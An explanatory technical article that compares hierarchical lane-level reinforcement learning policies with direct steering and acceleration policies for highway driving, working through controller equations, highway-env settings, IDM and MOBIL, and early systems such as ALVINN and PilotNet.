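# Hierarchical versus end-to-end learned control for highway driving

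## Two ways to let a learned system drive on a highway

A learned highway driver is a program that drives a car on a motorway and gets at least some of its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. There are two main ways to build one. In hierarchical control, a neural network picks a named behaviour, such as "change to the left lane", and a classic controller, which engineers design by hand, turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. In direct control, the network outputs the steering and acceleration itself, many times a second. In designs between these two, the network outputs, for example, a target speed or a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. How the designer divides the work between the network and the controller affects how easily the system learns, how well it drives, and how much anyone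 can know about its behaviour in advance.

### Three levels of the driving task

The idea of splitting driving into layers is older than learned driving systems. *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles* (2017) traces one version to a 1971 lecture by the Dutch psychologist J. A. Michon. Engineers still use his three levels (strategic, tactical and operational). The usual reference for them today is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines levels 0 to 5 of automation.

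Strategic effort is deciding whether to make a trip, when, and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, which includes deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes and choosing a suitable speed. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration to keep the car in its lane or avoid a sudden obstacle. *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the timescale as minutes or hours for strategic decisions, seconds for tactical ones and hundreds of milliseconds for operational ones. Each level constrains the one below it. For example, a driver who has decided to save time will want to overtake a truck that a driver with an hour to spare would stay behind.

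Driving software often follows the same pattern, with one extra layer. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes a route planner that passes its plan to a behaviour planner. The behaviour planner sets up manoeuvres for a trajectory planner, which produces a path and speed profile for the controller. Strategic decisions play little part in what follows, because SAE International excludes them from what it calls the dynamic driving task, and both hierarchical and direct control take the route as given. The two designs differ in how they treat the border between the tactical and operational levels.

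The border between the tactical and operational levels is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the European approval rules for fully automated vehicles, includes "executing the manoeuvre" in the tactical function. Its operational function covers small changes that maintain lane position or the distance to other vehicles, and immediate reactions to avoid a crash. SAE International classes all control of lateral motion through steering as operational. The steering during a lane change is therefore arguably tactical under the European definition and operational under SAE's, so a designer who wants to leave the operational level to a classic controller has to specify where that level begins.

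### A car behind a slow truck

The running example is a car driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the right lane of a motorway. A truck 60 metres ahead is travelling at 22 m/s in the same lane. Another car, travelling at 36 m/s, is approaching from behind in the left lane.

The gap to the truck shrinks by 8 metres every second, so the car will reach the truck's bumper in 7.5 seconds if nothing changes. This is not yet an emergency. To settle two seconds behind the truck, which is 44 metres at 22 m/s, the car has 16 metres in which to lose 8 m/s of relative speed. Decelerating at 2 m/s² for four seconds is enough. The car could instead move left at once, or slow down a little, let the faster car go by and then move left.

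The best of these options depends heavily on how far back the faster car is. If it is 150 metres back, it needs 25 seconds to draw level, so the self-driving car has time to overtake the truck first. If it is 20 metres back, moving left puts the self-driving car roughly half a second ahead of it. If it is 45 metres back, it draws level after 7.5 seconds, which is when the self-driving car would run into the truck.

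In Michon's terms, deciding to stay on the highway until a certain exit is strategic, choosing whether to brake, change lanes or wait is tactical, and making the small steering corrections that keep the car in its lane is operational.

Reasonable people disagree about the tactical part. Liu and colleagues studied almost this scene in a driving simulator. The automated car drove at 90 km/h, 40 to 80 metres behind a car doing 80 km/h, while a third car followed in the adjacent lane, 10 to 60 metres back, at 80 to 100 km/h. The automated car either changed lane or stayed, and the person inside pressed a key to approve or disapprove. A model that learned from one person's feedback matched that person's choices 86.1% of the time on average, compared with 75.7% for models without this personal adjustment. There were only four participants, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they fit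 the everyday observation that passengers disagree about whether the same overtake is sensible or reckless, so a learned driver cannot simply look up one manoeuvre that is correct for everyone.

### What is particular to highways

Highways are the easiest place to give a policy a short list of manoeuvres. The lanes are marked, everyone in view travels in the same direction, and nearly everything a driver does is some combination of keeping the lane, changing lanes to the left or right, and speeding up or slowing down. Highway scenes also need less interpretation. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two scenes in which a car's sensors report similar free space ahead. In the city scene, a school has just let out and children may step from between parked vehicles, so the car cannot safely use the free space at normal speed. In the highway scene,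 there is a queue in the right lane, and they judge that the car can reasonably treat the free space as drivable.

Speed pulls the other way. For a simple model of a car that ignores tyre slip, the sideways acceleration that results from a small steering error is

a = v² · δ / L

where v is the speed, δ the error in the angle of the front wheels (in radians) and L the distance between the axles. Take an error of half a degree and an axle distance of 2.8 metres. At 10 m/s the sideways acceleration is about 0.3 m/s², and after one second the car is 16 centimetres off its line. At 30 m/s the same error gives 2.8 m/s² and a displacement of 1.4 metres, which is enough to carry a car of ordinary width from the middle of its lane across the marking. Real tyres slip, so real cars respond somewhat less. Still, tripling the speed multiplies the effect by nine, and any system that outputs steering on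 a highway has to be accurate and quick to correct itself.

### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the function that maps what the car observes to an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set during training. The policy's action interface is the kind of output it produces, such as a lane choice, a target speed, a trajectory or a steering command.

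In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. At each time step the program observes the state of the traffic, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The designer writes the formula for the reward. It might add a little for every second near the desired speed and subtract a great deal for a collision. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

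R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about a third as much. The sum matters because the consequences of driving decisions come late. Behind the truck, braking reduces speed immediately, whereas moving left may seem to have no downside until the faster car arrives. Learning by trial and error produces many mistakes, so this kind of training mostly happens in simulated traffic.

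Imitation learning needs no reward. The designer records what human drivers observed and did, then adjusts the policy until its outputs match theirs. Its weakness is that no set of recordings can include every situation a car will meet, as Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. Reinforcement learning can explore beyond the recordings, but it uses data less efficiently. Some developers therefore start with imitation and refine the result with reinforcement learning.

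Neither design is tied to one training method. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier system that used imitation learning for lane-level decisions, learning from human demonstrations when to leave the lane. Reinforcement learning has also produced many policies that control steering.

### What each design hands to the car

*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) describes a simple example of hierarchical control, a highway agent from the car maker Ford. Its policy receives 27 numbers. Twenty-four give the relative distance and speed, lengthwise and sideways, of up to six surrounding vehicles, the nearest ahead and the nearest behind in each of three lanes. The other three are the car's own speed, sideways position and sideways speed. The engineers note that these inputs are a minimum and are not enough for tasks such as taking an exit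 ramp. The policy outputs one of 12 actions, each combining one of four speed choices (maintain, accelerate, brake, brake hard) with one of three lane choices (keep, left, right). Below the policy, a classic feedback controller computes the steering.

When the car is behind the truck, such a policy might select "change left, maintain speed". The controller then shifts its target position sideways by one lane width and steers towards it, accounting for the road's curvature, the car's heading and the time the manoeuvre should take. The network does not determine the shape of that movement and can only keep selecting the same action or switch to another, for instance to cancel the lane change.

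A direct policy instead outputs a pair of numbers perhaps 20 times a second, such as a wheel angle of 0.4 degrees to the left and an acceleration of 0.2 m/s². A five-second lane change takes a hundred of these pairs, and none is labelled "lane change". An observer sees a lane change because the car ends up in the other lane. But the policy can produce movements that the menu of 12 leaves out, such as drifting half a metre to the left for a better view past the truck, or adjusting speed and sideways movement together.

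The action interface also influences the choice of learning algorithm. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) find in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that value-based methods are common where the actions are discrete behaviours. These methods estimate the return of each available action and choose the highest, which is simple when there are 12 to compare. Steering angles are continuous and can't be compared one by one, so direct control mostly relies on methods that adjust the policy's output itself.

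Nageshrao and colleagues argue for splitting the task because a method that learns decisions and actuation together may need a lot of training data, while feedback control already handles actuation. This is a reason to expect an advantage from the split, but experiments have to show whether there is one. The lower-level controller can also be learned, and Li and colleagues list several hierarchical systems in which a second learned policy does the steering. Here, though, "hierarchical control" means a learned upper part with a classic lower part unless stated otherwise.

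### Two questions inside "end-to-end"

People often call these two designs "modular" and "end-to-end" driving, but the term "end-to-end" causes much confusion. Kapse uses it in the common sense of a network that maps raw sensor data, such as camera images, directly to steering, throttle and braking. This definition specifies both the input and the output of the learned part, which are separate choices.

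The policy may receive raw sensor data or a list of tracked vehicles, with their positions and speeds, from separate perception software. It may output a manoeuvre, a trajectory or actuator commands. Any of these inputs can be combined with any of these outputs.

| Input to the learned policy | Output of the learned policy | What other software still does |
|---|---|---|
| List of tracked vehicles | Lane-level action | Perception before it; speed and steering control after it |
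| List of tracked vehicles | Steering and acceleration | Perception before it |
| Raw sensor data | Trajectory | A controller that follows the trajectory |
| Raw sensor data | Steering and acceleration | Nothing essential between sensors and actuators |

The Ford agent belongs in the top row. ALVINN, a small network from 1989 that turned camera and laser images into steering commands, comes close to the bottom row. The term "end-to-end" is most misleading in the third row, where a system learns everything from camera images to trajectory. Such a system is end-to-end in the sense that its designers trained it as one piece, but a classic controller may still turn the wheel. When one does, it is wrong to say that a neural network is steering the car or that no hand-written control code remains. The term is useful in the narrow sense of a system trained as a whole from its input to its output,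 but readers learn little from it unless the writer names that input and output.

The choice of input affects what a policy can respond to, whatever its output. A list of vehicles is compact, but it contains only what the perception software puts there. Kapse notes that object detectors typically report a box and a category for each object and drop the rest of the scene. In the truck example, the list would give the faster car's position and speed but might omit its flashing headlights. A policy that receives the images could in principle use the flash, though it would first have to learn what it means. Most current systems keep perception separate. Ullrich and colleagues describe the state of the art as predominantly modular, with learned components increasingly used inside the modules.

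A comparison between hierarchical and direct control is fair only if both systems get the same input. If one system gets a list of vehicles and chooses lanes while the other gets camera images and steers, a difference in their driving could come from the input or the type of control.

### Three properties at stake

The choice of action interface affects the quality of the driving and three other properties that matter to passengers, other road users and the authorities that approve cars.

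Interpretability is how well a person can tell what the system is doing and why, for example whether the car is drifting left because it has begun to overtake the truck or is just holding its lane badly. Predictability is how accurately an observer, such as the driver coming up at 36 m/s, can foresee what the car will do next. Verification means showing that a property, such as never moving left into too small a gap, holds for every case in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the cases someone chose to try.

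## Lane-level actions and the classic controllers that carry them out

The open-source traffic simulator highway-env, which Edouard Leurent released in 2018, lets users choose between hierarchical and direct control. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Actions* describes three action interfaces. With ContinuousAction, the policy directly sets the acceleration (up to 5 m/s² either way) and the steering angle. DiscreteAction divides each of those ranges into steps, three by default, which gives nine combinations. DiscreteMetaAction offers five named actions: LANE_LEFT, LANE_RIGHT, FASTER, SLOWER and IDLE.

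DiscreteMetaAction is hierarchical because the policy chooses among five named actions, and a speed controller and a steering controller turn that choice into acceleration and steering. DiscreteAction also has a short list of actions, but it is not hierarchical, because each of its nine actions is a fixed pair of acceleration and steering values and the policy therefore still steers the car directly.

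Farama's *Highway* specifies the default task, in which the car shares a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles for 40 seconds. The car earns reward for driving between 20 and 30 m/s and for staying in the lanes on the right, and loses reward for a collision. The policy picks an action once a second and the simulator updates the car's motion 15 times a second, so the controllers carry out each action over 15 updates.

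### From a named action to steering and acceleration

A lane-level action in highway-env changes at most one of two stored setpoints, the target lane and the target speed. According to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*, LANE_LEFT moves the target one lane to the left if the car is close enough to reach it. FASTER and SLOWER find the allowed speed (20, 25 or 30 m/s) nearest to the car's current speed and set the target one step above or below it. Below 20 m/s, SLOWER speeds the car up because the lowest target is 20 m/s. IDLE leaves both setpoints alone. An unavailable action, such as LANE_LEFT in the leftmost lane, counts as IDLE, though a designer can also remove it from the agent's options beforehand (action masking).

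The speed controller is a single line:

a = K · (v_target − v)

Here a is the acceleration, v the current speed and K the gain, which is 1/0.6, or about 1.67 per second. This is a proportional controller, because the command is proportional to the error. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the policy selects SLOWER, the target drops to 25 m/s and the controller brakes at 8.3 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The braking eases as the error shrinks, and after one second the car is travelling at about 26 m/s.

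Steering takes two proportional controllers, one for position and one for heading. Farama's *Control* sets them out as equations, to which the source code adds the last line below:

v_lat = −K_lat · y

ψ_target = ψ_lane + arcsin(v_lat / v)

ω = K_ψ · (ψ_target − ψ)

β = arcsin(l · ω / 2v)

δ = arctan(2 · tan β)

Here y is the car's distance from the centre of the target lane, and v_lat is the target sideways speed that the controller computes to close that distance. ψ is the car's heading, and ψ_lane is the lane's heading a little way ahead. ω is the target turning rate, l is the car's length (5 metres), β is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of motion, and δ is the angle of the front wheels. The gains are K_lat = 1/0.6 and K_ψ = 1/0.2 per second.

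Suppose the lanes are 4 metres wide and the policy picks LANE_LEFT at 30 m/s. The car is now 4 metres from the centre of its target lane. The controller commands a sideways speed of 6.7 m/s, which requires pointing the car 12.8 degrees to the left, so it turns the front wheels by 10.6 degrees. The sideways acceleration briefly reaches about 34 m/s², which is more than three times gravity and more than any road tyre can deliver. The simulator's basic vehicle model ignores friction, so the simulated car still swerves across most of the lane in about a second. A policy trained this way learns to time lane changes that take one second. On a car that needs five seconds, the same choice could put it in front of a vehicle that has closed the gap in the meantime.

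### How the network picks from the list

Many lane-level policies learn by Q-learning, one of the value-based methods. It estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each traffic situation s: the return the car can expect if it takes that action now and the best available action at every later step. These numbers have to be consistent with one another, and the Bellman equation expresses how:

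Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

E is the average over what the other traffic might do, r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the situation one step later, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

In this example with invented numbers, the car is behind the truck and γ = 0.9. IDLE gives a reward of 1.0 this second and leads to a situation whose best action is worth 5, so its value is 1.0 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. SLOWER gives a reward of only 0.5 but leads to a situation whose best action is worth 6, so its value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9. The policy picks SLOWER because its value is higher, even though its immediate reward is lower.

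If there are few enough situations, the program can keep the values in a table. *A Hierarchical Architecture for Sequential Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* (Moghadam and Elkaim, 2019) did this for a small grid world with the actions left, stay and right. In one row of the table, the values for these actions were 7.84, 8.11 and 9.61, so the agent moved right. Most of the other rows still held only zeros after 50,000 training steps, because the agent had never been in those situations and a table can't apply experience from similar ones. The agent passed 99.14% of the cars it met and collided with the rest.

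Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the situation as input and outputs one value per action. The car then carries out the action with the highest value. During training, the program stores each step it experiences, draws random batches from this memory, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared error

( r + γ · max Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

Q_old is an older copy of the network, which the program updates only occasionally so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. To make sure the car tries everything, the program sometimes takes a random action, usually less often as training goes on. With networks in place of the table, Moghadam and Elkaim's agents completed 100,000 evaluation steps without a collision.

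The maximum in this formula tends to be an overestimate because it favours actions that the network rates too highly. Many highway agents therefore use double deep Q-learning, in which the current network selects the next action and the older copy estimates its value.

The method does not require a list of vehicles as input. *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghoreishee, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep Q-network for highway-env that takes overhead images of the scene and laser-scanner data as input and still outputs a high-level decision.

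### Manoeuvres of unequal length

The Bellman equation above treats every action as lasting one step. A change of speed fits into a second or so, whereas a lane change on a real road takes several. The options framework, which Richard Sutton and colleagues developed, handles the difference. De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, apply it to highways and define an option as a triple (I, π, χ):

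- I, the initiation set, contains the situations in which the option may start.
- π, the internal policy, outputs the steering and acceleration at every time step while the option runs.
- χ, the termination condition, gives for each situation the probability that the option ends there.

For "change left", the initiation set could be every situation with a lane to the left and enough room in it. The internal policy would be a steering controller like the one above. The termination condition could be 1 once the car is within 20 centimetres of the new lane's centre and 0 before that. An ordinary action is the special case that may start anywhere, always outputs the same command and ends after one step.

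The upper policy now chooses among options, and only when the previous one has ended. The value of an option o that lasts d steps becomes

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(d−1)·r_d + γ^d · max Q(s′, o′) ]

where s′ is the situation when the option ends. The exponent d matters a good deal. With γ = 0.9 per second, whatever follows a five-second lane change should count for 0.9⁵ = 0.59 of its value. A program that treated the lane change as a single step would use 0.9 instead, and would overrate everything that comes after it by half.

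The standard highway-env set-up avoids the problem in a cruder way. The policy chooses an action every second, even if the last manoeuvre is unfinished, and the target lane stays in memory. If the policy chooses IDLE during a lane change, the car therefore completes the change; otherwise it stays in its current lane.

This lets the policy reverse its decision partway through a lane change, which can cause problems. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that also made a decision once a second, while the steering controller below it took two to three seconds to change lanes. When there was no penalty for lane changes, the agent repeatedly chose changes in opposite directions, and the vehicle drove along between two lanes. Adding a penalty of 1 for each lane change fixed this.

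Options that always run to completion would also have prevented it. But if the 36 m/s car appeared halfway through the lane change, the upper policy couldn't abort the change unless the designer had written that case into the termination condition. De Cooman and Suykens also use a learning method that updates the values at every step while an option is running, which they need to run separate options for speed and lane at the same time.

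### Behind the truck, with two different controllers

The speed controller in highway-env uses only the target speed and the current speed, so the policy alone has to maintain the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the car is 60 metres behind the truck and already at its target speed of 30 m/s, IDLE produces zero acceleration, and the car hits the truck after 7.5 seconds if the policy keeps choosing IDLE.

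The policy's choice of speeds is also rather coarse. One SLOWER action brings the car down to 25 m/s, still 3 m/s faster than the truck. A second brings it down to 20 m/s, and the car falls back. The truck's 22 m/s isn't among the available target speeds, so to follow it the policy has to keep switching between 20 and 25 m/s, and each switch begins with 8.3 m/s² of braking or acceleration.

The other vehicles in the simulator don't drive like this. They use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. The acceleration is

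dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)² ]

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

The symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used below |
|---|---|---|
| v | current speed | 30 m/s |
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| s | gap to the vehicle ahead, bumper to bumper | 60 m |
| s\* | desired gap | from the second formula |
| Δv | closing speed | 8 m/s |
| s₀ | gap in standing traffic | 2 m |
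| T | time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1.6 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 0.7 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.7 m/s² |
| δ | how acceleration tails off near v₀ (not the wheel angle here) | 4 |

The last five values come from Hoel and colleagues, who slightly rounded those of Treiber and colleagues. They describe a relaxed driver. With nearly the same values, Treiber and colleagues calculate that a car takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h. An ordinary car can accelerate much faster, but they consider this typical of everyday driving.

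The first two terms in the bracket accelerate the car towards its desired speed, and the third brakes it when the gap is too small. In the truck example, the desired gap is 2 + 48 + 110 = 160 metres. The 110 metres come from the closing speed and would be zero if the two vehicles had the same speed. Since the car already drives at its desired speed, the first two terms cancel, and the acceleration is −0.7 × (160/60)² = −5.0 m/s².

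The same instruction, "keep lane", now makes the car brake. It brakes harder than the 2 m/s² that would be enough, because the example starts in a situation that the model would normally have avoided by braking earlier. At 160 metres from the truck, it would already have been slowing at 0.7 m/s². The braking eases to about 2 m/s² within a second, and the car eventually settles 44 metres behind the truck, a two-second gap at 22 m/s. Because this controller keeps the car's distance, a policy above it doesn't have to learn to do so.

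There is a hand-written rule for the lane choice as well. MOBIL, which stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", is a 2007 model by Arne Kesting, Treiber and Helbing. As Farama's *Behavior* sets it out, a driver changes lane if two conditions hold. The first is about safety:

ã_n ≥ −b_safe

The second is about benefit:

(ã_c − a_c) + p · [ (ã_n − a_n) + (ã_o − a_o) ] ≥ Δa

Each a is the acceleration the Intelligent Driver Model predicts if the car stays in its lane, and each ã is the acceleration it predicts if the car changes lane. The letter c marks the car itself, n the vehicle that would be behind it in the new lane, and o the vehicle behind it in the old lane. The limit b_safe is the hardest braking the car may force on the new follower. The politeness factor p weights the other two drivers' gains and losses, and Δa is the smallest gain that justifies a lane change.

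Hoel and colleagues used b_safe = 4 m/s², Δa = 0.1 m/s² and p = 0. With these settings and a clear road ahead in the left lane, the benefit for the car behind the truck is 5.0 m/s², since moving left lets it stop braking. The decision then depends on how far back the faster car is. At 150 metres, the faster car's predicted braking is 0.8 m/s², so MOBIL changes lane. At 45 metres, it is 8.7 m/s², so MOBIL keeps the car behind the truck. The threshold is about 66 metres. In highway-env, where b_safe is 2 m/s² according to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, the threshold would be about 94 metres with the same car-following values.

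Together, the car-following model and MOBIL form a complete highway driving controller with no learned components. They are the usual baseline for learned policies. A lane-level policy can be thought of as replacing MOBIL, or MOBIL and part of the car-following model.

### Other ways to track a setpoint

A purely proportional controller has a known weakness. On a hill that costs the car 0.5 m/s² of acceleration, the speed controller in highway-env would settle 0.3 m/s below its target, because it needs an error in order to produce any command at all. A PID controller adds two terms:

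u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·de/dt

Here u is the command and e is the error. The integral term builds up as long as an error persists, which removes the error, and the derivative term damps the response when the error is changing quickly. Scenic, a language for writing simulated driving scenarios, comes with one PID controller for speed and another for staying on a path.

Pure pursuit is a geometric method for steering along a path. The controller picks a point on the path some distance ahead and steers along the arc that leads to it. AV2's *Control* gives the wheel angle as

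δ = arctan(2·L·sin α / L_d)

where L is the distance between the axles, L_d the distance to the chosen point and α the angle between the car's heading and the line to that point. The lookahead distance decides how abrupt the steering is. Take an axle distance of 2.8 metres, a speed of 30 m/s and a target point 4 metres to the side. With the point 30 metres away, the wheels turn by 1.4 degrees and the sideways acceleration is about 8 m/s². At 60 metres the acceleration is 2 m/s², a quarter as much.

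Model predictive control requires more computation. At every step, the controller uses a mathematical model of the car to predict its motion over the next few seconds under possible sequences of steering and acceleration. It searches for the sequence that minimizes an objective, typically a combination of distance from the setpoint and harshness of control, and carries out only the first command before starting again. Its main advantage here is that the designer can set explicit limits, such as a maximum sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². A controller with that limit would not command the swerve in the highway-env example.

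### The early highway agents

Several groups put reinforcement learning on top of classic controllers between 2017 and 2019. Two of their papers name the level of the decision in their titles. Mustafa Mukadam and colleagues presented *Tactical Decision Making for Lane Changing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* at a workshop in 2017, and Branka Mirchevska and colleagues published *High-Level Decision Making for Safe and Reasonable Autonomous Lane Changing* in 2018. *Prediction Based Decision Making for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2022) cites both.

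Hoel and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, wanted to avoid having to anticipate and write a rule for every traffic situation. They trained an agent to drive a simulated truck and trailer, 16.5 metres long in total, on a three-lane road with eight cars around it. One version of the agent chose only the lane, and the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the speed. The other version also chose among four accelerations: 2, 0, −2 and −9 m/s². In both versions, a classic steering model carried out the lane changes.

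With their better network design, both agents finished all 1,000 evaluation episodes without a collision. The agent that chose only lanes was about as fast as the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL (a ratio of 1.01), and the agent that also controlled speed was 10% faster. Hoel and colleagues conclude that a driver should not completely separate speed decisions from lane decisions.

The 10% gain is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, though the conclusion may well be right. The faster agent could accelerate at 2 m/s², while the baseline was limited to 0.7 m/s². The baseline was also set to stay 1.6 seconds behind other vehicles, about 40 metres at the truck's top speed, whereas the agent lost reward only when it came within 4.8 metres of one. Some of the gain could therefore come from harder acceleration and closer following. The surrounding cars also never changed lanes,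 which made the traffic easier to learn.

With a simpler network, the agent that chose only lanes avoided a collision in 98% of episodes, while the agent that also controlled speed avoided one in 86%. So the classic speed controller helped most when the learned part was weak.

Researchers gave different reasons for the split. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that methods that treat lane changing as a control problem overlook what matters further ahead, such as an exit or a traffic jam. Besides their point about training data, Nageshrao and colleagues at Ford note that people also decide on a manoeuvre and then use the wheel and pedals to perform it. Moghadam and Elkaim expected the split to be more reliable in real cars because no single network has to turn uncertain sensor readings into actuator commands. They also noted that driver-assistance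 systems took a long time to become as good as they are, and saw no guarantee that one network would match them.

These engineering arguments are sensible, but none of the three studies compared its agent with a policy that steers. Hoel's team and the Ford team compared their agents with hand-written models, and Moghadam and Elkaim compared several kinds of Q-learning with one another.

The agents also differ in what their actions mean, as the table shows for two common instructions in four systems. Where the policy can choose to change speed, "keep lane" also means keeping the current speed.

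| System | "Keep lane" 60 m behind the truck | Duration of "change left" |
|---|---|---|
| highway-env, five actions | Holds 30 m/s | Most of the way in about 1 s |
| Hoel and colleagues, lanes only | Brakes at about 5 m/s² | 2 to 3 s |
| Hoel and colleagues, lanes and speed | Holds 30 m/s | 2 to 3 s |
| Nageshrao and colleagues | Holds 30 m/s unless a separate safety check intervenes | 5 s |

(The trucks that Hoel and colleagues simulated could not reach 30 m/s, so their rows show what the same controllers would do with the example car.) Readers therefore can't tell much about how a car moved from a report that an agent "chose to keep its lane" unless they also know the controller. For the same reason, a policy from one of these systems can't simply be used in another, even if the lists of actions match word for word.

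### A finer list

The five-action list and highway-env are both still in use. In *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network*, Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026) split each of the five actions except "keep lane" into two sizes. The resulting nine actions are "keep lane", a half and a full lane change to each side, and two sizes each of speeding up and slowing down.

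The aim was to make tracking easier by giving the controllers smaller jumps to follow. The control laws above show why this should work. In highway-env, halving the sideways offset roughly halves the initial steering, and halving the change in target speed exactly halves the initial acceleration.

On the simulator's highway task, the agent with nine actions collected more reward than the one with five from about 100,000 training steps onwards, and it learned more steadily. Contreras and colleagues attribute this to quicker reactions and fewer collisions. They ran this comparison only on the highway task, arguing that a finer choice of lane position has little use at intersections and roundabouts, which have fewer lanes. Part of the benefit may also come from softening the steering controller in highway-env, which is so aggressive that it carries out a full lane change with an impossible swerve.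 A gentler controller might have produced some of the same benefit with the original five actions.

The finer list also shifts some of the work from the controller to the policy. If half a lane change means half a lane's width, its target is the line between two lanes, and the car will stay there unless the policy follows up with another action. Hoel and colleagues' truck ended up in that position because of a flaw in its reward. With nine actions, that position is one of the available targets, and the policy has to make sure the car only passes through it.

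## Networks that output steering and acceleration directly

A direct policy has no classical controller below it to correct its steering or speed. The best-known early systems learned to steer from camera images by imitating a driver, while a person or a separate controller managed the speed.

### Learning to steer by imitation

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network has 1,217 inputs, nearly all of them from a coarse camera image and a laser range image. These feed 29 intermediate units and then 45 output units that stand for curvatures from sharp left to sharp right. The van follows the curvature of the most active output unit. After training on 1,200 computer-generated road images, the network drove the van at 0.5 m/s along a 400-metre path through woods.

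A later version of ALVINN learned from a human driver in about five minutes. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of returning to it. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau solved this by shifting each camera image in software, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and correcting the steering direction to match. This version drove at up to 20 mph (8.9 m/s), the van's top speed. ALVINN eventually ran on real highways in light traffic at 55 mph, according to *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* in the VisionBib bibliography.

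The chip maker NVIDIA revived the idea with a much larger network, later called PilotNet. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained it on video from about 72 hours of driving. Its single output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so the output is zero when the car drives straight. Training minimized the mean squared difference between this output and the driver's steering. The engineers also added shifted and rotated images, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

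On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each takeover lasts six seconds, as the engineers assumed in their simulator tests, that is about one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, with no takeovers. That run was probably a little lucky, because *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that early versions averaged about 10 km between takeovers on the same road. At that rate, only about one 10-mile run in five would have none.

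A network trained on squared error tends to average the recorded actions when more than one is right. If half the recorded drivers behind a slow truck steer one degree left and the other half go straight, the output with the smallest error is half a degree left, which none of them chose. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which documents an open-source camera-based policy, describes the same effect at forks in the road, where the averaged path runs between the lanes. A network that picks from a list of manoeuvres avoids this problem, and ALVINN's 45 separate outputs reduced it.

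### How a steering error moves the car sideways

The earlier estimate of how speed magnifies a steering error came from the kinematic bicycle model. This model treats the two wheels on each axle as one and ignores tyre slip, so each wheel rolls exactly where it points. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) use it in *Testing Between the Test Cases* to find the largest allowable steering error for a lane-keeping network.

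A car with speed v, wheel angle δ and axle distance L turns at the rate

ψ̇ = (v/L) · tan δ ≈ v·δ/L

If the wheel angle is wrong by a constant amount Δδ, the error in the car's heading after t seconds is

Δψ = v·Δδ·t/L

The car then moves sideways at the speed

ẏ = v · sin Δψ ≈ v²·Δδ·t/L

Adding this up over T seconds gives the lateral offset:

y = v²·T²·Δδ / (2L)

With a wheelbase of L = 3 m, a steering error of 0.5 degrees (0.0087 radians) held for T = 1 s moves the vehicle sideways by about 0.12 metres at 8.9 m/s, the top speed of ALVINN's van, and by 1.3 metres at 30 m/s.

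Ghalan and colleagues simulated a car with 67 centimetres of lane on either side. From test drives, they estimated that a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The calculated limit for a lasting steering error is 0.84 degrees at their test speed of 8.9 m/s. Under the same assumptions, the limit would be 0.07 degrees at 30 m/s.

Because T is squared, the duration of an error matters as much as the speed. At 30 m/s, a half-degree steering error that lasts a twentieth of a second moves the car 3 millimetres sideways. But it leaves the car pointing a quarter of a degree off course, so it drifts sideways at 13 centimetres per second until another command corrects it.

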